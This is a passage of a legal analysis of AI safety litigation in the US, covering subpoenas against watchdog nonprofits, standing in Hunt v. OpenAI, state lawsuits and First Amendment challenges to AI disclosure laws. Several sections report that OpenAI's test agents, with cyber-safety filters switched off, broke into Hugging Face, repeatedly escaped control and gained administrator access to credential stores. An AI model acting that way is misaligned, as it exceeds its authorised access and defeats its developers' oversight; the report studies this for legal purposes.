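James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that recipients would face large legal fees whether they complied or fought. To comply, they would have to search their records extensively and write detailed responses. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

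Some consequences continued after the groups had responded. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Without insurance, a watchdog has more reason to avoid publishing anything that might provoke a lawsuit.

The subpoenas also threatened people who had trusted the nonprofits with information. The Midas Project's report *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. The group had also helped organise an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures and held private information about the signatories. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI had requested, but a potential source could reasonably worry that the next recipient of a subpoena would give in.

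The dispute also took time and attention from the groups' main work. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. He waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to tell the full story because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow the bill. Bell said the subpoenas distracted from the restructuring.

### Risks for former employees

Former employees who sign a brief face other risks. OpenAI quickly dropped its threat to take departing critics' equity after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, exposed it in 2024. The twelve former employees who tried to file a brief in April 2025 therefore had less reason to fear that penalty. But former employees who still own shares in a private company often need its cooperation to sell them, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

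Ordinary confidentiality agreements are a separate problem. A court can compel a witness to testify despite such an agreement, but former employees sign amicus briefs voluntarily. Federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It also protects people who include trade secrets in a court filing made under seal (hidden from the public). Former employees with sensitive information may therefore be safer giving it confidentially to an attorney general than putting it in a public brief.

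### Legal protections and their limits

The US Constitution's First Amendment gives political groups some protection against having to reveal their supporters and internal discussions. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights group to hand over its membership list. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's rule requiring charities to report their major donors to the attorney general.

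The Ninth Circuit applied this protection to evidence in a private lawsuit in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). A group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part in political activity, for example by exposing them to harassment. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that its request is carefully tailored. Under that test, OpenAI would have struggled to justify demanding the names of all of Encode's donors. But *Perry* protected private, internal discussions of campaign strategy, so Calvin's messages to legislators might not have qualified. The protection also does little for donors whose support is already public.

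The First Amendment also protects people who petition public officials, but that does not guarantee that a lawsuit against them will end early. Musk argued that OpenAI's counterclaims targeted his warnings to the attorneys general, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*, but Gonzalez Rogers let the claims proceed. OpenAI would have a much weaker claim against a nonprofit that had written to the same officials but not tried to buy the company or build a competitor.

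California and many other states also have laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics, known as SLAPPs ("strategic lawsuits against public participation"). Under California's law, someone sued for speaking on a public issue can ask for an early dismissal, and the plaintiff must then show that the claim has a realistic chance of succeeding. A defendant who wins dismissal can usually recover legal fees. The law would help if an AI company sued Encode for defamation, but it would not normally have helped against the subpoena Encode received in 2025, because a subpoena is not a claim. Federal courts do not apply the law to claims under federal law.

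Under the federal rules, a judge can order a party or lawyer whose subpoena imposes an undue burden to pay the recipient's legal fees. But the recipient usually has to ask the court for that order, and a group with one employee may not be able to afford more litigation to recover what it has already spent.

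## Can someone sue to prevent an AI catastrophe that has not happened?

Anyone who asks a federal judge to prevent an AI catastrophe must first prove standing, and few plaintiffs who fear a future harm can do that. State courts are more open to such suits, and governments are better placed than private groups to bring them.

### What a federal plaintiff must show

Plaintiffs in federal court need standing because the US Constitution lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies". The injury must be personal to the plaintiff, concrete, and either actual or imminent. A judge checks for such an injury, what caused it, and whether a ruling could remedy it before asking whether the defendant broke any law.

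The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), in which conservation groups challenged a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from a duty to protect endangered species. Two of their members had seen the habitats of threatened animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back "some day". The Court held that this vague hope did not make their injury imminent.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made the timing requirement stricter. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they feared that the government would use a new law to listen to their calls with contacts abroad. The Court said a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and it listed five things that would all have to happen before anyone intercepted a call. It also refused to count the money the plaintiffs had spent on avoiding surveillance as an injury, since otherwise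 people could give themselves standing by spending money because of a fear. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes required only a "substantial risk" of harm, and courts have treated that as an alternative test in later decisions.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages. The risk that a business might one day see the alert was not a concrete harm to the other 6,332. But the Court added that someone facing a risk of future harm may seek an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial enough. A plaintiff trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would therefore have a better chance seeking an injunction than damages.

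Imminence is still the hardest part to prove. For AI to cause a catastrophe, a company might have to build a much more capable model, the model would have to pursue harmful goals or reach someone who misused it, and every safeguard would have to fail. This resembles the chain of events in *Clapper*. The "substantial risk" standard is easier to meet but still requires evidence. *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (Hussain and Kahn, 2024) summarises a copyright case in which news publishers could not convince the judge of even a modest prediction, that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles. The judge thought the possibility was remote because OpenAI had used so much other material in training.

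One accident also doesn't prove that another is likely. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man during a traffic stop. He could seek damages, but the Supreme Court would not let him seek an injunction against chokeholds because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again.

Federal judges also reject "generalized grievances" that a plaintiff shares with the whole public, and a catastrophe would injure everyone. This rule is a much smaller obstacle for a plaintiff who alleges a risk of death than for one who complains of damage to society or poor regulation. The Supreme Court has said that a concrete harm can support standing even if many people suffer it, and death is concrete and personal.

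The last difficulty is the remedy. An order against OpenAI would not bind Google, Anthropic or a lab in China, so a judge may doubt that the order would make the plaintiff any safer.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

All these difficulties arose in the suit that Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, filed against OpenAI on 6 May 2025, representing himself. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety, and that the proposals had failed early. He wanted a judge to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures, most of which he said it had already endorsed. The measures included spending 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research, restoring oversight of its management and guarding against election manipulation.

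Hunt relied on five claims under state law:

- public nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares
- breach of the public trust, a doctrine in Hawaii's constitution that protects natural resources
- defective product design
- failure to warn of a product's dangers
- negligent design

OpenAI asked Judge Jill Otake to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company argued that Hunt had no sufficient injury, that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that he was raising policy questions no court could resolve. Hunt answered that Hawaii already had the law he needed. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) quotes him citing the state's 2024 settlement of a climate suit by young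 residents as a model for preventing irreversible harm from technology.

Otake dismissed the complaint on 17 September 2025. Her order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), addresses the injury first. Hunt had alleged that in Hawaii professional jobs could disappear, tourism could suffer, and AI systems might misrepresent Hawaiian culture and language. Otake quoted eight such passages and italicised words such as "could", "may" and "potential". She found the harms too speculative to be imminent and too general to be concrete.

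She also found that they were not particular to Hunt, since every resident of Hawaii faced the same risks. Hunt pointed to his expertise and years of advocacy. In response, Otake cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled that a man's professional insight into computers gave him no right to sue. The man had challenged an alleged policy of launching nuclear missiles on a computer's warning of attack. Otake also quoted a California judge who had told the plaintiffs in *Cousart v. OpenAI* that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" when he dismissed their earlier complaint about AI's dangers to humanity.

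Otake agreed with OpenAI that even if the court granted the remedy Hunt sought, competitors with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt had cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although other countries would keep emitting them. Otake said that case was different because Congress had given people a right to challenge the agency's decision, which relaxes the usual requirements for suing. Hunt had no such right against OpenAI.

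This part of the ruling is open to argument. Under *Massachusetts*, a remedy can be good enough if it reduces a risk without removing it. If a defective OpenAI product threatened Hunt personally, an order against OpenAI would also remove that threat whatever Google did. But Hunt's proposed remedy was poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. A ban on ChatGPT in Hawaii would not stop OpenAI from training and running a dangerous model on the mainland, and a disaster on the scale he feared would still reach the islands.

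Otake permanently rejected the public trust claim because that duty binds the state, not private companies. She let Hunt rewrite the other four claims, since he could "conceivably" describe an injury that met the test. She didn't decide whether those claims were sound under Hawaii law, or whether AI safety is a political question for Congress and the president. She also noted that OpenAI did not seem to dispute that AI carries certain risks.

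Hunt tried again with an amended complaint and a new request for an injunction, and on 9 October Otake ordered OpenAI to respond to both, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). A week later, Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported OpenAI's answer that the harms were still only possible future ones and that an order against a single company would not cure them. No outlet appears to have reported how the case ended.

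### The collider and the climate

Seventeen years earlier, in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), the same court in Honolulu had heard a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The plaintiffs, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, feared it might create a black hole or another form of matter that would consume the planet. They argued that American agencies had helped pay for the collider without first doing the environmental study that federal law requires for major federal actions.

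Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case. She held that the project was not a major federal action, because the United States had contributed only $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and did not control it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner lacked standing. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and a report by an American agency would not have required the European organisation that ran the collider to stop.

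Hunt had much better scientific support than Wagner. Scientists had studied the collider's safety and found no danger, whereas many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This support made little difference to standing, because Otake dismissed Hunt's case for failing to tie the danger to himself and to an order she could make, not because the danger was imaginary.

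*Juliana v. United States* is a better guide to what happens when judges do accept the danger. In 2015 twenty-one young people sued the federal government for supporting fossil fuels. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit held in 2020 that some of them had concrete injuries from climate change, such as a home damaged by floods, and that government policy was arguably a substantial cause. The majority still ordered the case dismissed because the plaintiffs wanted a court-supervised plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, which it thought only elected officials could draw up. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, but the Ninth Circuit ended the case in 2024 and the Supreme Court declined to revive it in 2025.

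A plaintiff who asked a judge to supervise the safety of all advanced AI would probably meet the same objection. A judge could much more easily write and enforce an order to keep one model offline until its developer completes a specified test.

### When a small probability is enough

Federal judges sometimes let people sue over small risks. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged exemptions that let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. first held that the added risk was too small for standing, but on rehearing the same judges held that the group did have standing.

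An industry group that took part in the case estimated that the exemptions gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer. The council had nearly 500,000 members, so about 2.5 cases could be expected among them, and the judges inferred that two to four members would develop cancer. This inference was enough to give the council standing, although it lost on the substance of its claim.

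Suppose an AI safety group of the same size finds an expert who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. The same arithmetic would seem to give the group an overwhelming case.

| | Skin cancer from the exemptions | Extinction from AI, on the expert's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected victims among 500,000 members | 2.5 | 50,000 |
| Chance that at least one member is a victim | About 92% | 10% |

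The comparison is misleading because of the difference shown in the last row. People get skin cancer more or less independently of one another, so in a large membership somebody will very likely fall ill. Extinction would kill all the members or none of them, so recruiting another million people would raise the expected number of deaths without making the event any more likely.

Even so, a 10% risk of death is surely substantial if a judge believes the figure. But it has a very different basis from the cancer risk in *NRDC*. Scientists can estimate cancers from measured links between ultraviolet exposure and disease in large populations, and even the industry's own figure supported standing in that case. Extinction from AI has no precedent, so an expert's estimate of the risk is a judgement, and other well-informed experts give figures many times higher or lower. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Gonzalez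 Rogers kept such estimates from the jury, partly because Stuart Russell had taken them from other people.

The figures also differ in scope. The skin cancer estimate covered only the exemptions that the council wanted to overturn, whereas a general estimate of AI risk covers every developer in the world over decades. A plaintiff suing OpenAI would need to show how much an order against OpenAI would reduce that risk. If OpenAI's customers and researchers moved to a less careful competitor, the order might barely reduce the risk or might even increase it.

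*NRDC* is also a weaker precedent than it was. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let an environmental group rely on the statistical likelihood that some of its members would be harmed, and required it to identify at least one member who would be. The Court made an exception for harms that affect every member, which might help a plaintiff who feared extinction, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the harm was imminent.

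Evidence of how AI systems have behaved would be more persuasive than a forecast. If a company's agents repeatedly broke into other firms' computers, one of those firms could show a measurable chance of another break-in. Its lawsuit would be about the break-ins rather than extinction, but an order to contain the agents might reduce the risk of both.

### State courts

The constitutional limit on federal judges does not apply to state courts, which set their own rules on standing. Otake pointed this out when Hunt cited Hawaii decisions that were more generous to public-interest plaintiffs. Hunt could have filed in state court because all his claims came from state law. OpenAI could then have moved the case to federal court because it was based in another state. But a federal judge who finds no standing in such a case must normally send it back, so OpenAI would have gained little from the standing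 argument that worked against Hunt.

LASST sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In July, agents running on OpenAI's test models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. LASST accuses OpenAI of violating a California anti-hacking law. It alleges that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous cyber operations (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

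Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said it acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. LASST was not itself the victim of the hack, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff challenge unlawful business practices that have cost it money or property. LASST says it lost dozens of staff hours, diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack.

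That would be a weak argument in federal court, where the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot gain standing simply by spending money. California is more permissive. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), its supreme court held that a doctors' group had standing because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy that threatened the group's mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count, which may be why LASST's complaint mentions three briefings. OpenAI could answer that a nonprofit devoted to AI safety was only doing its normal work. The company has called the suit "completely without merit".

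LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The law covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

LASST is seeking injunctions and no damages. One would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. The hacking law already prohibits much of this, though breaching a court order can bring faster and harsher penalties. Because the order would cover only knowing access, it could also be less useful against agents that escape without their developer noticing. An order to keep specific safeguards on during tests would do more to prevent another escape.

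Suing in state court solves the problem of standing, but a plaintiff must still identify a law that the company has broken. Hunt's product liability claims would have been hard to win in any court, because product liability normally compensates people a product has already injured.

### Duties on federal agencies

Another approach is to sue an agency for failing to study a danger. This worked in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and others challenged a federal health agency's approval of a University of California experiment to release genetically engineered bacteria outdoors to protect crops from frost. In 1984 a judge stopped the experiment because the agency had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread. An appeals court upheld that order in 1985, though it lifted a wider ban on approving similar experiments.

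Rifkin had to prove only that the agency had skipped a step the law required, not that the bacteria would cause a disaster. This kind of claim makes standing easier to establish. Under *Lujan*, someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam can demand a missing environmental study without showing that the study would stop the dam. The plaintiff still needs a concrete interest, such as living nearby. Even if the plaintiff wins, the agency can do the study and then approve the project. In Rifkin's case, scientists released the bacteria in 1987.

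The approach is hard to use against AI companies because a private company doesn't normally need an environmental study to train a model. A data centre that needs a federal permit might require one, but that study would mostly cover power, water and land. In 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies about what such studies must cover. Congress could make it easier to sue by requiring an agency to assess dangerous models before release and letting affected people sue if it did not. That would create the legal right that Otake found missing from Hunt's case.

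### Human rights law

European courts have gone further in ordering governments to prevent future harm. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled for Urgenda, an environmental foundation, and required the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Dutch law lets foundations sue in the public interest, so Urgenda did not need to find a resident with a special injury. The court rejected the government's argument that Dutch cuts would hardly affect the climate, reasoning that each country must do its part. This is nearly the opposite of Otake's reasoning about OpenAI's competitors.

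In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found part of a climate law unconstitutional because it set too few rules for cutting emissions after 2030, which might later lead to drastic limits on young people's freedom. The judges said people can be personally affected even when very many others are too. Parliament tightened the law within months.

AI safety advocates could borrow the argument from climate cases that governments must act before harm becomes irreversible, but they lack much of the evidence those cases relied on. Governments had accepted the main findings of climate science and signed agreements with numerical targets. The Dutch court took its 25% emissions cut from a range that international scientists had published and the Dutch government had endorsed. There is no comparable figure for how safe an AI model must be.

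Both rulings were also against governments. A Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024, though it agreed that Shell had some duty to limit its emissions. An American plaintiff cannot use the European Convention, and *Juliana* suggests that federal judges would resist a similar argument based on the US Constitution.

### Governments as plaintiffs

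A state attorney general can sue over a public nuisance without having been personally harmed, because the job includes protecting the public. In November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its testing. He wants an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits.

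Bonta has much stronger evidence of future danger than Hunt had. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. With that record, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that another loss of control is speculative. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces. Hunt's case failed partly for a similar reason, but a state enforcing its own laws doesn't have to sue every offender at once.

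Florida has asked for an order closer to the one Hunt wanted. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). On 28 September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). He argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). Unlike a ban on sales in Hawaii, a halt to development would stop a model before anyone could use it. It would also raise the harder question of whether a county judge in Florida should control what a California company builds for the whole world.

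Governments have won preventive orders on uncertain evidence. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the United States and several states sued a company that was dumping mining waste into Lake Superior and releasing dust into the air. The waste and dust contained fibres resembling asbestos. Nobody could show that the fibres had made anyone ill or calculate how likely they were to. A federal appeals court still ordered the company to clean up its air emissions and move its waste onto land. But because the danger was not imminent, the court gave the company time to make these changes and let it keep operating.

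In federal court, even a government must show an injury of its own when it predicts future harm. A day before Hawaii sued oil companies, the United States filed a case to stop it from doing so. Judge Helen Gillmor, who had also dismissed the collider case, dismissed this one in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026). According to ELR's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026), the court reasoned that guesses about how an unfiled lawsuit might end did not amount to a concrete injury.

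### Should a government have to prove imminence?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main proposal already before Congress.

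This would give the government a problem much like Hunt's. Congress can remove any standing problem for a federal agency by authorising it to enforce a law. But under Anthropic's bill, the agency would still have to prove imminence to win.

A strict test would stop officials from blocking a competitor's model, or one whose answers they disliked, because of a vague fear, and an independent judge would check their evidence. But the most useful time to stop a dangerous model may be before anyone can prove that disaster is close. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no court can recall every copy. The evidence in *Reserve Mining* justified precautions but would have failed a test that required imminent danger.

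Much would depend on how judges read "imminent". The Supreme Court has said that, under a federal hazardous waste law, the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. On that reading, a model that could already help someone make a biological weapon might pose an imminent risk on the day of its release, even if no attacker had appeared. If judges instead followed *Clapper* and required the catastrophe itself to be certainly impending, the government could almost never act in time.

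## What can advocates add when companies and governments sue each other over AI rules?

Tamlyn Hunt's suit failed for lack of standing, but an AI company challenging a safety law has little trouble showing standing because the law applies directly to it. Government lawyers then defend the law, and safety groups usually take part only by filing friend-of-the-court briefs. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over AI laws. Anthropic sued the US Department of War (the Defense Department) for punishing the company after it refused to lift limits on the use of its models.

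### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data behind any system they offer to Californians. The law gives a non-exhaustive list of twelve topics the summary must cover, including the data's sources or owners, its size, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. It sets no penalty, but Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, the statute LASST later used against OpenAI.

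xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from a group that campaigns for AI accountability, lists xAI's claims. The company argued that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets and was too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, though it also published a summary.

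### When can a state make a business speak?

The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. A law that makes a company publish something it would rather keep to itself therefore regulates its speech, and a judge must choose how sceptically to review that law, a choice that often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), both at LawAI, set out three standards of review in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

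| Standard | When it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone must say | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Required disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

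The most lenient standard comes from a dispute over a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer told potential clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs consumers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in leaving facts out.

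To get this lenient review, a state must show that its law concerns commercial speech. The narrowest definition covers only speech that proposes a sale, but the Ninth Circuit uses a wider one. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), it upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they set their prices, because the reports gave buyers useful information even though the reports were not advertisements.

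The information must also be factual and uncontroversial, and some judges have read that requirement more strictly since *NIFLA v. Becerra* in 2018. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about abortion services, a subject the Court considered controversial. The Ninth Circuit later let Berkeley require a notice about radiation from mobile phones, but it blocked California's cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

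Musk's social media company won an important precedent for xAI in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required platforms to report how they dealt with hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make a platform publish its existing rules, but it applied strict scrutiny to this law and blocked the reporting requirement because it made companies reveal their opinions on controversial topics.

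### How the trial judge ruled

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for the Central District of California, refused to block AB 2013. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his decision. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they would help people choose between models. A customer might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on certain medical data. xAI said California was trying to influence the views expressed by Grok, xAI's chatbot, but Bernal found nothing in the law to support that.

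Bernal was inclined to consider the required information factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under that stricter standard. Evidence might show, for instance, that the summaries did little to help consumers or that the law required more than necessary. A possibility was not enough for an injunction, so California won, but the judge's reasoning left open the chance that the law would later be struck down.

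### The LASST coalition's brief

xAI appealed, and on 22 July LASST filed an amicus brief for California. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) asks the Ninth Circuit to uphold Bernal's decision and to rule that *Zauderer* is the right standard. As in *McKinniss*, LASST cared about the reasoning as well as the result. A ruling under *Zauderer* would make other AI disclosure laws easier to defend, whereas a narrow win under intermediate scrutiny would invite more challenges.

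LASST compared the summaries to the ingredient list on food packaging. Food companies must disclose saturated fat and drug makers must disclose unsafe doses, even if they would rather not. xAI's lawyers had also compared training data to ingredients at the hearing before Bernal, when arguing that the data was a trade secret. LASST also found that xAI had quoted the Supreme Court selectively. xAI said the Court had "defined" commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, but the opinion says "usually defined".

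To support the lenient standard, LASST relied on the mobile phone case, in which the Ninth Circuit held that a government can require disclosures for reasons other than preventing deception. It also argued that a summary could hardly force xAI to endorse the state's opinions, since xAI would write it and could add any explanation it liked. xAI had treated the law's concern with biased data as political, but LASST answered that bias is often a technical fault. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will predict weekend traffic badly.

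Bonta had told the court a week earlier that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). LASST mostly reinforced the state's case on that point. It added more detail about who would use the information, such as financial advisers who must be able to explain their tools to clients, and companies that could be liable if a model had learned from stolen or private data.

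Nineteen organisations, including LASST, and ten individuals signed the brief. Encode and the Secure AI Project work on AI policy, while Fairplay campaigns for children, the Electronic Privacy Information Center for privacy, and the National Association of Voice Actors for performers who want control over how their voices are used. The individuals included Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig and several First Amendment scholars. xAI argued that the law satisfied only consumer curiosity, and LASST cited the coalition's size and breadth in its press release as evidence against that. This evidence is modest, because advocacy groups are not typical customers, but it helps to show that people want the information for many practical reasons.

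The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a separate brief. Its *xAI v. Bonta* summarises the institute's argument for a relaxed standard when a law helps accurate information about products reach the public. That support is useful to California because a free-speech organisation has good reason to be wary of laws that compel speech.

The LASST brief contains almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and its argument never mentions biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Leaving this out was sensible because judges can accept that parents care about a chatbot's training data without deciding whether AI threatens humanity. CAIDP planned to make the safety argument more directly in its own brief. It said that removing certain training data was probably the best safeguard against the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that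 outsiders can't check whether a developer has done so unless it discloses its data.

A high-level summary may not let them check either. Popular AI describes OpenAI's summary as grouping the company's data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. Such categories don't reveal whether a model was trained on papers about making viruses more contagious. This makes the law harder to defend. Vaguer summaries burden xAI less, but they also do less for children, privacy or safety. Under intermediate scrutiny, California would need to show that they do enough.

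### xAI's best reply

xAI's most persuasive argument is that California's reasoning has no obvious limit. It developed the point in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which urged the Supreme Court to review the Oregon drug-price case. Customers would love to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. If a state may demand any information that customers would find useful, xAI argued, it could demand the formula for Coca-Cola. The brief quoted a similar warning that Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, had given as an appeals judge in 2014.

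xAI also said that the right mix of data gives its models their competitive edge. Even a partial account of its sources, it told the Ninth Circuit, could show rivals what to collect.

LASST's brief has a partial answer, because *Zauderer* covers only factual information and excludes undue burdens. Those limits would stop a state from demanding a company's opinions, but they might not protect a secret formula. The food label suggests a better limit, since it lists ingredients without giving the recipe. AB 2013 fits that limit if "high-level" means what it seems to mean. The law's open-ended list of topics makes the limit less secure, but xAI would have a stronger complaint if California demanded a specific secret. According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers say xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish.

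The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over, and AB 2013 remains in force.

### From training data to catastrophic risk

LASST expects the ruling on AB 2013 to affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and the RAISE Act imposes similar duties. A ruling in favor of AB 2013 would help these laws, but it would not settle whether they are constitutional, because a risk report contains much more judgement than a data summary.

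Nine days before the xAI hearing, a Ninth Circuit panel drew a closely related distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the judges treated each kind of disclosure. The judges did not discuss AI, so the table's last column is only an analogy.

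| Climate disclosure | Ruling at this early stage | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A company's emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Probably constitutional, under intermediate scrutiny | A summary of training data, or a count of safety incidents |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders | Probably unconstitutional, under strict scrutiny | An account of what other people do with a model |
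| A report on the financial risks of climate change | Probably unconstitutional, under strict scrutiny | A forecast of catastrophic risk |

The first row favors AB 2013. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority accepted emissions figures as commercial speech because they were factual and came from the company's own operations. A summary of training data is similar, although xAI could object that a developer may not know who owns every item it copied from the web.

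The case in the last row suggests that AI safety laws could face similar challenges. In the climate report, companies had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their plans. The judges thought this forced companies to express value-laden opinions on a political subject. A report on catastrophic risk also requires predictions that experts disagree about, such as whether a model might escape its developer's control. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit had already blocked a California law that made online services assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content.

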